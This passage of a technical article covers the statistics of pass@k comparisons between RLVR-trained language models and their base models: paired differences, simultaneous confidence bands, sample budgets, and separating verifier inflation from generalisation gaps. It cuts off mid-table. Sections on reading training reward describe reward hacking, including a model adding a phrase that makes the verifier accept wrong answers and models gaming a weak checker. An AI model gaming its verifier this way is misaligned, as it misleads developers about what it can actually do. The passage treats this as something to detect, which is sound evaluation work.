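Evaluators sometimes fit a statistical model to the counts of correct answers and extrapolate to a larger k. This works poorly because n samples are too few to distinguish success rates far below 1/n. Yang gives the example of two problems with success probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. In 256 samples, the first produces no correct answer 77% of the time and the second almost always produces none, so both counts are usually zero. Yet pass@4096 is 0.98 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The extrapolation therefore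 depends on the fitted model's assumption about how many unsolved problems are of each kind.

Yang tested this on 3,000 problems with five models trained from the same base model, four with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, which means training directly on worked solutions. The fit used 256 samples per problem, and Yang recorded its predictions before drawing any more. Near k = 256 the predictions were reasonable. The fit predicted that the GRPO models would fall behind between k = 196 and k = 321, and they actually fell behind between k = 178 and k = 234. At k = 4,096 the fit predicted a difference from the base model of −0.003 for the fine-tuned model and +0.012 for one GRPO model. The measured differences were +0.008 and −0.003, so both predictions had the wrong sign. The measured differences were within the fit's 90% intervals, but these were about 0.06 wide, roughly ten times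 the size of the effects.

A claim about k = 4,096 therefore needs at least 4,096 samples on each problem that affects the result at that k. Yang drew them only for the 700 problems that at least one model had solved no more than 8 times in 256 attempts. The other 2,300 were so easy for every model that setting the differences between models to zero beyond k = 256 added an error below 0.00002. This reduced the number of samples per model from 12.3 million to about 3.6 million, including the initial 256 attempts per problem. The 4,096 samples were all new, so the selection of hard problems did not bias them.

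### The paired difference D(k)

Let p_i be the base model's success probability on problem i and q_i the trained model's. The paired difference is

D(k) = average over problems of [(1 − p_i)^k − (1 − q_i)^k]

D(k) is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's. To estimate it, the evaluator applies the unbiased estimator to both models on each problem i and subtracts to get the difference d_i(k). The average of these differences over m problems estimates D(k), and their standard deviation divided by √m is the estimate's standard error.

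Both models must attempt the same problems because problems usually vary in difficulty much more than the two models differ in ability. If each model's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.35 across problems, testing the models on two separate sets of 1,060 problems would give a standard error of about 0.015 for the difference in pass@1. The standard error was about 0.004 in Yang's comparison of DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, which tested both on the same 1,060 competition problems with a 32k-token limit.

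When k = n, each d_i is +1 if only the trained model solved the problem, −1 if only the base model did, and 0 otherwise. In that comparison, with 128 samples per problem from each model, 33 problems were solved only by the base model, and the measured difference of −0.020 implies that 12 were solved only by DeepScaleR. The difference at k = 128 therefore comes from 45 of the 1,060 problems, and counting these gives a standard error of 0.006.

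The two pass@k curves don't show how many problems each model solved that the other didn't, and the standard error of the gap between the models depends on those counts. Yue and colleagues reported that a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its RLVR version on MinervaMath at k = 128, and took this to mean that it could solve around 9% more of the problems. On 272 problems, that is a net difference of about 24. Suppose each model drew exactly 128 samples per problem. If the base model alone solved 30 problems and the trained model alone solved 6, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points. If those counts were 80 and 56, it would be 4.3 points, and the gap would be barely twice its standard error.

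On a small benchmark, only a large difference between two models can be statistically significant. At a single k chosen in advance and equal to n, an exact sign test treats each problem that only one model solved as a coin toss. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six such problems, even if the same model solved all of them. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME, six problems amount to a difference of 20 percentage points.

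### Why error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover

Many papers plot pass@k curves for two models and identify a crossover where the curves meet. Some add a 95% error bar at each k. These bars are valid for a single k chosen beforehand, but a crossover involves two values of k, because one model must lead at the smaller k and trail at the larger one. Readers also search the whole curve for a crossover, and each additional k is another chance for noise to produce one.

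Neighbouring points on the curve come from the same samples, so sixty consecutive negative values may carry little more evidence than one. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 128 attempts and the trained model never does. That one success, which may be luck, makes the difference on this problem −k/128 at every k, which is about −0.01 at k = 1, −0.5 at k = 64 and −1 at k = 128. A few such problems can pull down the entire right side of the curve.

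The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for multiple tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 128 values of k, it widens the 95% limits from 1.96 standard errors on each side to about 3.55. This controls false alarms but is too strict here, because estimates at neighbouring values of k are strongly correlated.

Some papers compute error bars from several training seeds. These error bars show how much results vary across training runs, but they don't account for the choice of problems if every run uses the same benchmark.

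### A simultaneous band for the whole curve

Yang's September 2026 preprint constructs one confidence band for all values of k together. The procedure measures how far the estimated curve would typically be from the true one if the evaluator had drawn different problems and samples, and it accounts for the correlation between estimates at different k. It has six steps.

1. For each problem i, calculate d_i(k) at every k from 1 to K, where K is no larger than n.
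2. Average over the m problems to get the estimated curve, and calculate the standard error at each k.
3. Draw one random multiplier for each problem from a standard normal distribution. At every k, multiply the problem's deviation from the average, d_i(k) minus the estimate of D(k), by that same multiplier. Add the results over problems and divide by m. This gives one simulated error curve.
4. Divide the simulated curve by the standard error at each k and record its largest absolute value. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times (Yang uses 4,000). The value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed is the critical value.
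5. Draw the band at the estimated curve plus and minus the critical value times the standard error.
6. Certify a crossover only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

The method depends on using the same multiplier at every k in step 3. A problem that pulls the real curve down at k = 100 also pulls it down at k = 101, and the shared multiplier preserves this correlation in the simulated curve. With a new multiplier at each k, the simulated curve would jump around as if every k came from a separate experiment, and the band would be nearly as wide as Bonferroni's.

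The table shows selected values from Yang's band for DeepScaleR and its base model on the 1,060 problems.

| k | Estimated D(k) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0760 | +0.0655 | +0.0864 | Trained model ahead |
| 10 | +0.0104 | +0.0010 | +0.0198 | Trained model ahead |
| 12 | +0.0077 | −0.0018 | +0.0172 | Neither |
| 24 | −0.0011 | −0.0115 | +0.0093 | Neither |
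| 48 | −0.0094 | −0.0211 | +0.0023 | Neither |
| 61 | −0.0123 | −0.0246 | −0.0001 | Base model ahead |
| 128 | −0.0198 | −0.0359 | −0.0037 | Base model ahead |

The critical value here was about 2.55. Ordinary error bars of 1.96 standard errors would already have shown the base model ahead at k = 48, which the band does not show. With Bonferroni's 3.55, the upper limit at k = 128 would have been about +0.003, so the data would no longer have supported a loss there.

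The band also gives an interval for the first losing k, the smallest k at which the base model is truly ahead. The lower limit stays above zero from k = 1 through k = 10, so the first losing k is at least 11. The upper limit first falls below zero at k = 61, so the first losing k is at most 61. The estimated curve crosses zero at k = 22, but the true value could be anywhere in that interval. If the upper limit never falls below zero, the interval has no upper end, and the base model may never overtake the trained one.

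Yang also uses a one-sided test for the weaker claim that the trained model is worse at some k. The test uses the same shared multipliers, but its statistic is the lowest point of the curve relative to its standard error. A model that is worse at every k would also give a significant result, even though the curves never cross, so this test doesn't replace the band. An evaluator who tests several models should also correct for multiple comparisons. In Yang's first group of five comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.01, so DeepScaleR's 0.029 at the 16k limit was not significant after correction.

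In simulations, the 95% band contained the whole true curve between 94.4% and 95.2% of the time. For one model pair with 1,000 problems, the shared-multiplier test had a false alarm rate of 0.052 and detected a real loss with probability 0.22. The Bonferroni test was more conservative, with a false alarm rate of 0.015, and it detected the loss half as often, with probability 0.11.

These guarantees assume that the problems are independent draws from a larger population. Twenty variants of one template are not independent, so they should share a multiplier or count as a single problem. The band also treats both models as fixed, so it supports a conclusion only about these two sets of parameters. A second training run with another seed could produce a different curve.

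### More problems or more samples per problem

The variance of the estimated difference has two parts:

variance = (variance between problems + average sampling variance within a problem) / m

The first part exists because training helps some problems more than others and harms a few. It would remain even if the evaluator knew every success rate exactly. The second part comes from estimating those rates with n samples, so it shrinks as n grows. Adding problems reduces both parts.

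For example, suppose the variance between problems is 0.03 and the sampling variance with 128 samples per problem is 0.01. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is 0.0063. Drawing four times as many samples per problem cuts the sampling variance to roughly 0.0025 and the standard error to 0.0057. Using four times as many problems instead requires the same total number of samples and halves the standard error to 0.0032.

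Yang compared two such designs by simulation, using success rates fitted to DeepScaleR and its base model at the 16k limit. Both designs used about 1.02 million samples across the two models. With 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, the one-sided test's power (its probability of detecting the loss) was 0.88 at a significance threshold of 0.01. With 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem from each model, the power was 0.49.

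The figures are for one model pair, and the best split between problems and samples per problem will vary with how unevenly training affects the problems. An evaluation with 128 samples per problem also can't support claims about k above 128. Yang recommends setting n high enough to cover the largest k of interest and using the remaining samples for more problems.

The required budget rises steeply as the loss gets smaller. The table shows power at the 0.05 threshold for four of Yang's simulated comparisons. The last row is for a model Yang trained with GRPO in groups of eight rollouts. "Samples" means samples per problem from each model, and the budgets in the last column are totals for both models.

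| Comparison | Problems × samples | D(k) at the largest k | Power to detect a loss | Power to certify a crossover | Cheapest tested design with power 0.80 to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 32k limit | 1,060 × 128 | −0.019 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1,060 × 128 (0.27 million) |
| DeepScaleR, 16k limit | 1,000 × 256 | −0.011 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 4,000 × 128 (1.0 million) |
| ProRL, 16k limit | 1,000 × 256 | −0.009 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 8,000 × 256 (4.1 million) |
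| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1,000 × 256 | −0.004 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 32,000 × 256 (16.4 million) |

The loss in the last row is about a fifth of the loss in the first, and detecting it takes about 60 times as many samples. Most public mathematics benchmarks have far fewer than 32,000 problems, so an evaluator usually can't detect a loss this small at k = 256. In every row, certifying a crossover is harder than detecting a loss because the data must also support a gain at small k.

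### What "flat" can mean

A non-significant test does not show that training left pass@k unchanged, which is what reports on RLVR runs often mean when they call pass@k "flat" at large k. In the ProRL row above, the true difference is negative, but the test misses it 79% of the time because there is too little data.

A claim that D(k) is flat needs a margin, such as one percentage point, and a range of k. The simultaneous band supports the claim if both its limits stay within the margin throughout the range. For DeepScaleR, the band at k = 24 runs from −0.0115 to +0.0093. It includes zero, but its lower limit is outside a margin of 0.01, so the claim needs a wider margin at that k, such as 0.015. Over the whole range from k = 12 to 48, the limits reach −0.021 and +0.017, so the band supports a margin of 0.025 but not 0.02.

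A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to count as flat. At k = 4,096, the supervised fine-tuned model in Yang's experiment led its base model by 0.008, with a band from +0.0023 to +0.0137. The band excludes zero, so the lead is statistically significant, but the whole band is within a margin of 0.015. At the same k, the GRPO model with groups of four had a band from −0.0097 to +0.0030. That puts it within 0.01 of the base model, but the band includes zero, so we can't tell which model was ahead.

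The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit any band. It should reflect the smallest change that would alter a decision about the run. The margin is easier to judge when converted to a number of problems. For example, a margin of 0.01 on 1,060 problems allows a net change of about 11 problems. "Flat" describes only the average change across problems, since D(k) at k = n could be exactly zero with 30 problems newly solved and 30 lost.

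If the band extends past the margin on either side and also includes zero, the result is inconclusive. The report should give the band and the largest gain or loss it includes.

### Bayesian estimates and other metrics

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. For answers marked right or wrong, the method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n samples, the estimate for a problem is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging these estimates over problems gives the model's score, which is reported with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the prior and the data. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

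With the uniform prior, this score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so it is an alternative to pass@1 that comes with an error estimate. Hariri and colleagues report that its ranking stabilizes in fewer trials than that of pass@k. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it needed 44 trials per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k at k = 2, 4 and 8. But the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over 80 trials, so pass@k is penalized whenever it ranks models differently from pass@1, as it does in a crossover.

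The intervals also have a narrower scope than Yang's band, because they include the sampling variance within each problem but treat the problems as fixed. With 30 problems and 80 trials each, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed about 0.01, however different another 30 problems might be. Treating the problems as fixed is appropriate for ranking models on one exam, but not for a claim about competition mathematics in general.

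A uniform prior on a problem's success rate is a poor choice for estimating pass@k at large k. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, the posterior still gives an expected pass@256 of about 0.50, nearly all of which comes from the prior. Other priors may be more realistic for hard problems, but the estimate would then depend on which one is chosen.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists several metrics that use the same counts but emphasise consistency. Pass-hat@k is the probability that all k samples are correct, estimated by C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 12 correct answers in 16 samples, pass@4 is 0.999 while pass-hat@4 is 0.27. If training raises the success rate on such a problem to 0.95, pass@4 barely changes but pass-hat@4 rises to about 0.81. G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a chosen fraction of the k samples are correct, so it covers the range between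 pass@k and pass-hat@k. mG-Pass@k averages G-Pass@k over fractions from one half to one.

For graders that award partial credit, Walder and Karkhanis extend pass@k to the expected best score among k samples. Their unbiased estimator uses the same groups of samples and, like the one for pass@k, needs at least k samples.

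## Reading training reward, pass@1 and pass@k together

The paired difference D(k) and its band show whether held-out pass@1 and pass@k rose, fell or stayed within a chosen margin. Comparing those results with the training reward narrows down what a run did. In the table, pass@1 and pass@k are held-out scores from the independent grader, and k is large, such as 128 or 256. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. Each pattern can have several causes, so the last column gives a test that helps tell them apart.

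| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@k | Candidate causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Verifier accepts more wrong answers; memorised training problems; easier training mix; held-out set too small or near its ceiling | Regrade a sample of training rollouts with the independent grader |
| Up | Up | Flat | Probability mass shifting; better formatting; contaminated held-out problems; pass@k already near 1 | Repeat on newer, harder problems and against the base model's best prompt |
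| Up | Up | Down | Mass shifting that makes some rare solutions rarer; top-p removing them; noise | Check the simultaneous band, then repeat at temperature 1 without top-p |
| Up | Flat | Down | Training continued after pass@1 stopped improving | Compare with an earlier checkpoint |
| Up | Up | Up | New problems solved; k too small; base responses cut off; training verifier used as the held-out grader | Raise k and draw new samples on the newly solved problems |
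| Up | Down | Any | Reward hacking; training too narrow; evaluation settings unlike those in training | Regrade rollouts and read those that only the verifier accepts |
| Flat or down | Up | Any | Training problems already solved; harder training mix; reward logged after filtering | Score every checkpoint on one fixed set of training problems |

When training reward rises but pass@k stays flat, the evaluator needs pass@1 to interpret the result. If pass@1 also rose, the model probably became more reliable on problems it could already solve, although contaminated held-out problems can produce the same pattern. If pass@1 stayed flat, the extra reward did not carry over to the held-out problems, and the likely causes are reward hacking and memorised training problems.

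The held-out set may also be too easy or too small to show a change clearly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. The base model's pass@256 on MATH-500 was already 96.2%, so training could add at most 3.8 points. Such a high starting score can also hide losses. REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 4.2 points on MATH-500, but by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench, a harder set on which the base model started at 78.5%. On AIME 2025, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 6.6 points, but the set has only 30 problems, so this was a net loss of two problems.

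Mismatched training and evaluation settings can hide a real gain. If training rollouts can run to 16,000 tokens but the held-out evaluation stops at 4,000, a model that learned to write longer solutions may earn more reward without scoring any better on the evaluation. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published record of one practitioner's training runs, Verma (2026) reports that the decoding mode reversed one result. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points under greedy decoding but lost 23.6 points in thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering.

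### A worked example

Suppose a held-out set has 100 problems. The base model solves each of 40 easy problems with probability 0.5, each of 40 middle problems with probability 0.05, and each of 20 hard problems with probability 0.005. The table compares the base model with four invented training outcomes and lists success rates for the three groups in that order.

| Model | Success rates | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 | pass@4,096 |
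|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.541 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Reward hacking | 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.541 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Shifting, hard problems unchanged | 0.9, 0.3, 0.005 | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Shifting, hard problems harmed | 0.9, 0.3, 0.0005 | 0.480 | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.974 |
| New ability | 0.7, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the hacking run, the model learns to get wrong answers past the verifier. The training reward rises, but the true success rates and all the independent grader's scores stay the same.

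The two shifting runs have almost the same pass@1. Cutting the success rate on the hard problems to a tenth of its old value lowers pass@1 by only 0.001 but lowers pass@256 by 0.121. In that run, the trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model up to k = 46 and a lower one from k = 47. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly explains published crossovers by arguing that RLVR pushes some problems' success rates toward 1 and lowers others. Yue and colleagues also saw average pass@1 rise and pass@256 fall as training continued within a run.

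Both shifting runs appear to have widened coverage at k = 8. Their pass@8 is 0.244 and 0.237 higher than the base model's, compared with 0.303 higher for the run with new ability. Most of these gains come from the middle group, where the base model already has about a one-in-three chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. At k = 256, the base model solves nearly every problem in that group, so differences between the models come from the hard group.

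At k = 4,096, the base model also solves all the hard problems, and the gain from new ability disappears. The increase from 0.005 to 0.05 on the hard problems is easiest to see near k = 50, where the trained model solves about 92% of them and the base model about 22%. The run's overall gain is 0.153 at k = 64 but only 0.055 at k = 256, where it amounts to between five and six problems, barely enough for the exact sign test.

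A useful k is therefore between 1/q and 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate on the hard problems and q is the improved rate the evaluator hopes to detect. Here that range is 20 to 200. Success rates vary across a real benchmark, so the evaluator should report several values of k. In the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, GRPO raised MATH-500 scores by 13.0 points at k = 1, 5.5 at k = 2 and 0.8 at k = 4, but lowered them by 1.6 points at k = 8 and 3.2 at k = 256. An evaluator who stopped at k = 4 would have missed the loss of coverage.

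At k = 256, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k shrinks in both cases, from 0.724 for the base model to 0.464 and 0.344 in the shifting runs and 0.590 in the run with new ability. A smaller gap therefore doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, and evaluators need to compare pass@1 and pass@k separately with the base model's scores.

### Why the training verifier can't grade the held-out problems

If the hacking run's evaluator used the training verifier on the held-out problems, the hack would also raise those scores. Suppose the model learns a phrase that makes the verifier accept any answer, and adds it to half of its wrong responses. An easy problem then passes with probability 0.75, a middle one with 0.525 and a hard one with 0.5025. The held-out scores would be 0.611 at k = 1, 0.998 at k = 8 and 1.000 at k = 256. All three would rise with the reward, although the model solves the same problems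 as before.

Even rare false positives can greatly inflate pass@k, because one accepted wrong answer is enough to count a problem as solved. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong responses at random, a problem that the model can never solve has a measured pass@256 of 0.92, compared with a pass@1 of 0.01.

Whether a hack carries over to the held-out set depends on what triggers it. A phrase that fools a language-model judge may work on any question. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark where the model is supposed to give a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels the rule predicts. RLVR-trained models listed the labels without finding the rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks, and the same checker would reward this on new tasks too. But a wrong program that passes the three weak tests for one training task may fail the tests for every other task. Held-out scores from the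 training verifier could then stay flat while the training reward rises.

### Splitting the gap between reward and held-out accuracy

When the training reward ends well above held-out pass@1, the evaluator can split the difference into two parts. This requires regrading a sample of the training rollouts with the independent grader. Let A be their accuracy under that grader. Then

training reward − held-out pass@1 = (training reward − A) + (A − held-out pass@1)

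The first part, verifier inflation, comes from differences between the two graders' scores on the same responses. The second, the generalisation gap, comes from using the same grader on different problems. If the training reward includes format points or other terms, the calculation should use only its correctness component.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the same rollouts | 0.62 | 0.79 |
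| Held-out pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Verifier inflation | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Both runs have a total gap of 0.20. In Run 1, nearly all of it comes from responses that the verifier accepts and the independent grader rejects, so the next step is to read those responses. More varied problems would not stop the verifier from accepting wrong answers. In Run 2, the training answers are mostly correct, so repairing the verifier would do little. The likely explanations for that gap are memorised training problems or a harder held-out set.

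The training logs alone can't provide this split. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of training, that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The regraded sample can be fairly small. With 1,000 rollouts from 1,000 different problems, an estimated inflation of 0.18 would have a margin of error of about 0.024. Several rollouts from the same problem would add less information because their errors tend to be alike.

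Verifier inflation is the share of rollouts wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so the two kinds of error can cancel. In Run 2, if the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers, it wrongly rejects 7.9% of all rollouts. An inflation of 0.01 then means that it also wrongly accepts 8.9% of all rollouts, which is 42% of the incorrect rollouts. The evaluator should therefore report the two error counts separately.

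Both parts of the gap should also be measured at the start of the run, because either may have existed before training. Suppose that, under the independent grader, Run 2's base model scored 0.45 on the training problems and 0.30 on the held-out set. The training problems were then already easier for the model, and the generalisation gap grew by only 0.04, from 0.15, while held-out accuracy doubled. The held-out evaluation should use the same prompt, temperature and response limit as the training rollouts, or the gap will include the effect of any differences in settings.

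An experiment with weak unit tests shows why the starting value matters for reward inflation too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same 250 programming tasks with five seeds. One model in each pair was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. This is the experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey in which leaky tests inflated the reward but barely affected held-out accuracy.

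The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change Zhang could not distinguish from zero. The inflation in training reward was therefore mostly a constant offset, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. This result covers 400 steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out exploitation by larger models or in longer runs.

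The independent grader also makes mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. Counting every rejection as a false positive would have given roughly twice the number of confirmed errors.

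### Memorised training problems

A model can earn more reward by memorizing the answers to training problems. Those answers are correct, so the independent grader gives the same result as the verifier and the inflation stays low. Only the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set shows how little it learned beyond those answers.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Over the first five passes through the data, success on the training problems and pass@1 on MATH-500 rose together. Over the remaining 15 passes, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks combined, those later passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, so the model lost coverage and gained almost no reliability on held-out problems.

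The authors call this overtraining and interpret it as the model solving the same problems more reliably. The model may have memorised answers, or it may have become better at methods that suit the training problems but seldom help elsewhere. The two curves alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

To check whether the training gain depends on the exact problems, the evaluator can rewrite a sample of them with different numbers or wording, then test the base and trained models on the originals and the variants. If the base model scores 0.50 on the originals and 0.48 on the variants while the trained model scores 0.79 and 0.60, most of the gain depends on the exact problems. If the trained model instead scores 0.79 and 0.76, it has probably learned a method.

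Another useful comparison is accuracy on a random subset of the training problems, held out before the run. These problems match the rest in style and difficulty, but the model never trains on them. Suppose accuracy in Run 2 is 0.79 on the problems used for training, 0.63 on the held-out problems and 0.60 on the outside benchmark. Then about 0.16 of the generalisation gap comes from having trained on those particular problems, and only 0.03 from the benchmark being different or harder.

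The reward from the first pass through the data provides a check that takes less compute. The model attempts each problem before any update based on it, so the reward during that pass is close to a score on unseen problems, apart from verifier errors and duplicates. From the second pass onward, repeated exposure can contribute to the reward, so a jump at the start of the second pass would suggest memorisation.

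### When reward and pass@1 move in different directions

Rising reward with falling pass@1 is strong evidence of reward hacking if the evaluation settings match those in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls this combination the signature of hacking, but hacking can also occur without it. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that verifier errors could slow learning, make it plateau at a lower level, or cause collapse. During such a plateau, pass@1 is flat, and only regrading the rollouts will show whether verifier errors are the cause.

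Verma describes a run that trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward combined correctness with other terms, including one the model could earn for basing its answer on retrieved text even when the answer was wrong. Held-out exact-match accuracy fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the reward climbed to about 0.50. Allowing longer responses did not prevent the run's later collapse, and Verma attributes the failure to the structure of the reward.

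The case is plausible but not conclusive, since it comes from one practitioner's project. Two of Verma's evaluations of a later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained difference is larger than the reported decline, so the decline needs to be confirmed on one fixed evaluation.

A change in the training mix can move the reward even when the model hasn't changed. In the worked example, the base model earns 0.221 on a mix of 40% easy, 40% middle and 20% hard problems. If the mix changes to 80%, 15% and 5%, the same model earns 0.408. A curriculum that moves to harder problems lowers the reward. A model with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.005 earns 0.481 on the original mix and 0.202 once the easy problems are gone. Scoring each checkpoint on the same training problems removes this effect.

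Held-out accuracy can also rise after the training reward has stopped rising. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When a geometry problem was used instead, average benchmark accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, after training accuracy had levelled off.

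Some learning signal can remain at that stage. Each step used 128 groups of eight rollouts, so at 99% accuracy about 8% of groups, or around ten per step, would still contain a wrong answer and have unequal rewards. The training objective also included an entropy term, which encourages varied outputs. Without it, accuracy improved little after step 150. Training with the entropy term alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%, so part of the benchmark gain did not require the verifier. The study also attributes a large part of the gains to better formatting.

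The run also shows that verifier inflation on the training problem doesn't rule out a held-out gain. The reference answer was 12.8, but the exact value is about 12.699. A strict grader would reject 12.8, so inflation on that problem would be close to 1 by the end of the run, yet accuracy on MATH-500 had roughly doubled. Changing the reference to 12.7 made little difference, with a best score of 73.4% compared with 74.8% for 12.8. Changing it to 4, which is plainly wrong, reduced the best score to 57.0%, although the model also learned to give that answer and earned the reward. All these scores are somewhat too high because each is the run's best on the benchmark itself.

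Late in training, the model did overfit the sail problem. By step 1,860, its responses to that problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and it scored 74% on MATH-500. In a comparison run on 1,209 problems, training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000. Stopping training when the reward levelled off would have ended the sail run more than 1,400 steps too early and let the larger run continue at least 1,000 steps too long.

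## Checking whether the trained model solves problems the base model cannot

The argument that RLVR does not teach models to solve new problems rests mainly on the pass@k comparisons Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. Most later work on the question either extends their experiments or challenges an assumption behind their conclusion.

### The case that base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared released RLVR models with their base models in three domains.

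| Domain | Base models | RLVR versions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, MinervaMath, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

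Most of the mathematics results come from the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which were trained with GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The base and trained models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. Each model typically generated 128 samples per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model had the higher pass@k at small k, but the base model had the higher pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at small k but fell behind as k grew. The trend was the same in programming and visual reasoning. Raising a trained model's temperature to make its outputs as varied as the base model's improved its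 pass@k slightly, but the base model's pass@k was still higher.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 others. The table shows scores, in percent, during their longest GRPO run.

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
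| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in held-out pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4, a net loss of about 36 problems.

Their comparison of six algorithms gave more mixed results. On the same held-out problems, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored between 69.2% and 69.7% at k = 256, slightly above the base model's 69.1%, while GRPO, ReMax and DAPO scored below it. On MATH-500, all six scored above the base model. The GRPO figures in this comparison come from step 150, so the loss of coverage may depend more on how long training continues than on RLVR itself.

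### What the conclusion assumes

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what its RLVR version can solve. They reason that, given several hundred attempts, a model with a new ability should solve some problems that the base model can't. Since the base model solves at least as many problems, they infer that training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

The base model's higher pass@k shows that training added no new abilities only if the lead is larger than chance would produce and the base model's rare correct answers come from valid reasoning. The base model must also solve every problem that the trained model solves, and comparing their average scores can't establish this. Finally, the training runs must have been long enough for new abilities to develop, and the benchmarks must include problems that would reveal them.

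### How many crossovers have statistical support

Yang re-tested nine public RLVR models at token limits between 3k and 16k, using a simultaneous confidence band for the whole difference curve. The nine included four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study. All four crossed below their base models at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion for a supported crossover. It did so narrowly, with the upper limit of its band less than 0.001 below zero, and the crossover was no longer supported after correction for multiple comparisons.

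These results don't settle whether the crossovers were real or noise. All four curves end below zero or close to it, and a test with 1,000 problems often misses a loss of one or two points. Yang did not test MinervaMath, so this method has not confirmed the 9-point lead there.

The results are clearer in the comparison on 1,060 deduplicated competition problems, which used a 32k-token limit and 128 samples per problem. The counts of problems solved only by the trained model can be calculated from Yang's other figures.

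| Model | D(1) | D(128) | Solved only by trained model | Solved only by base model | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
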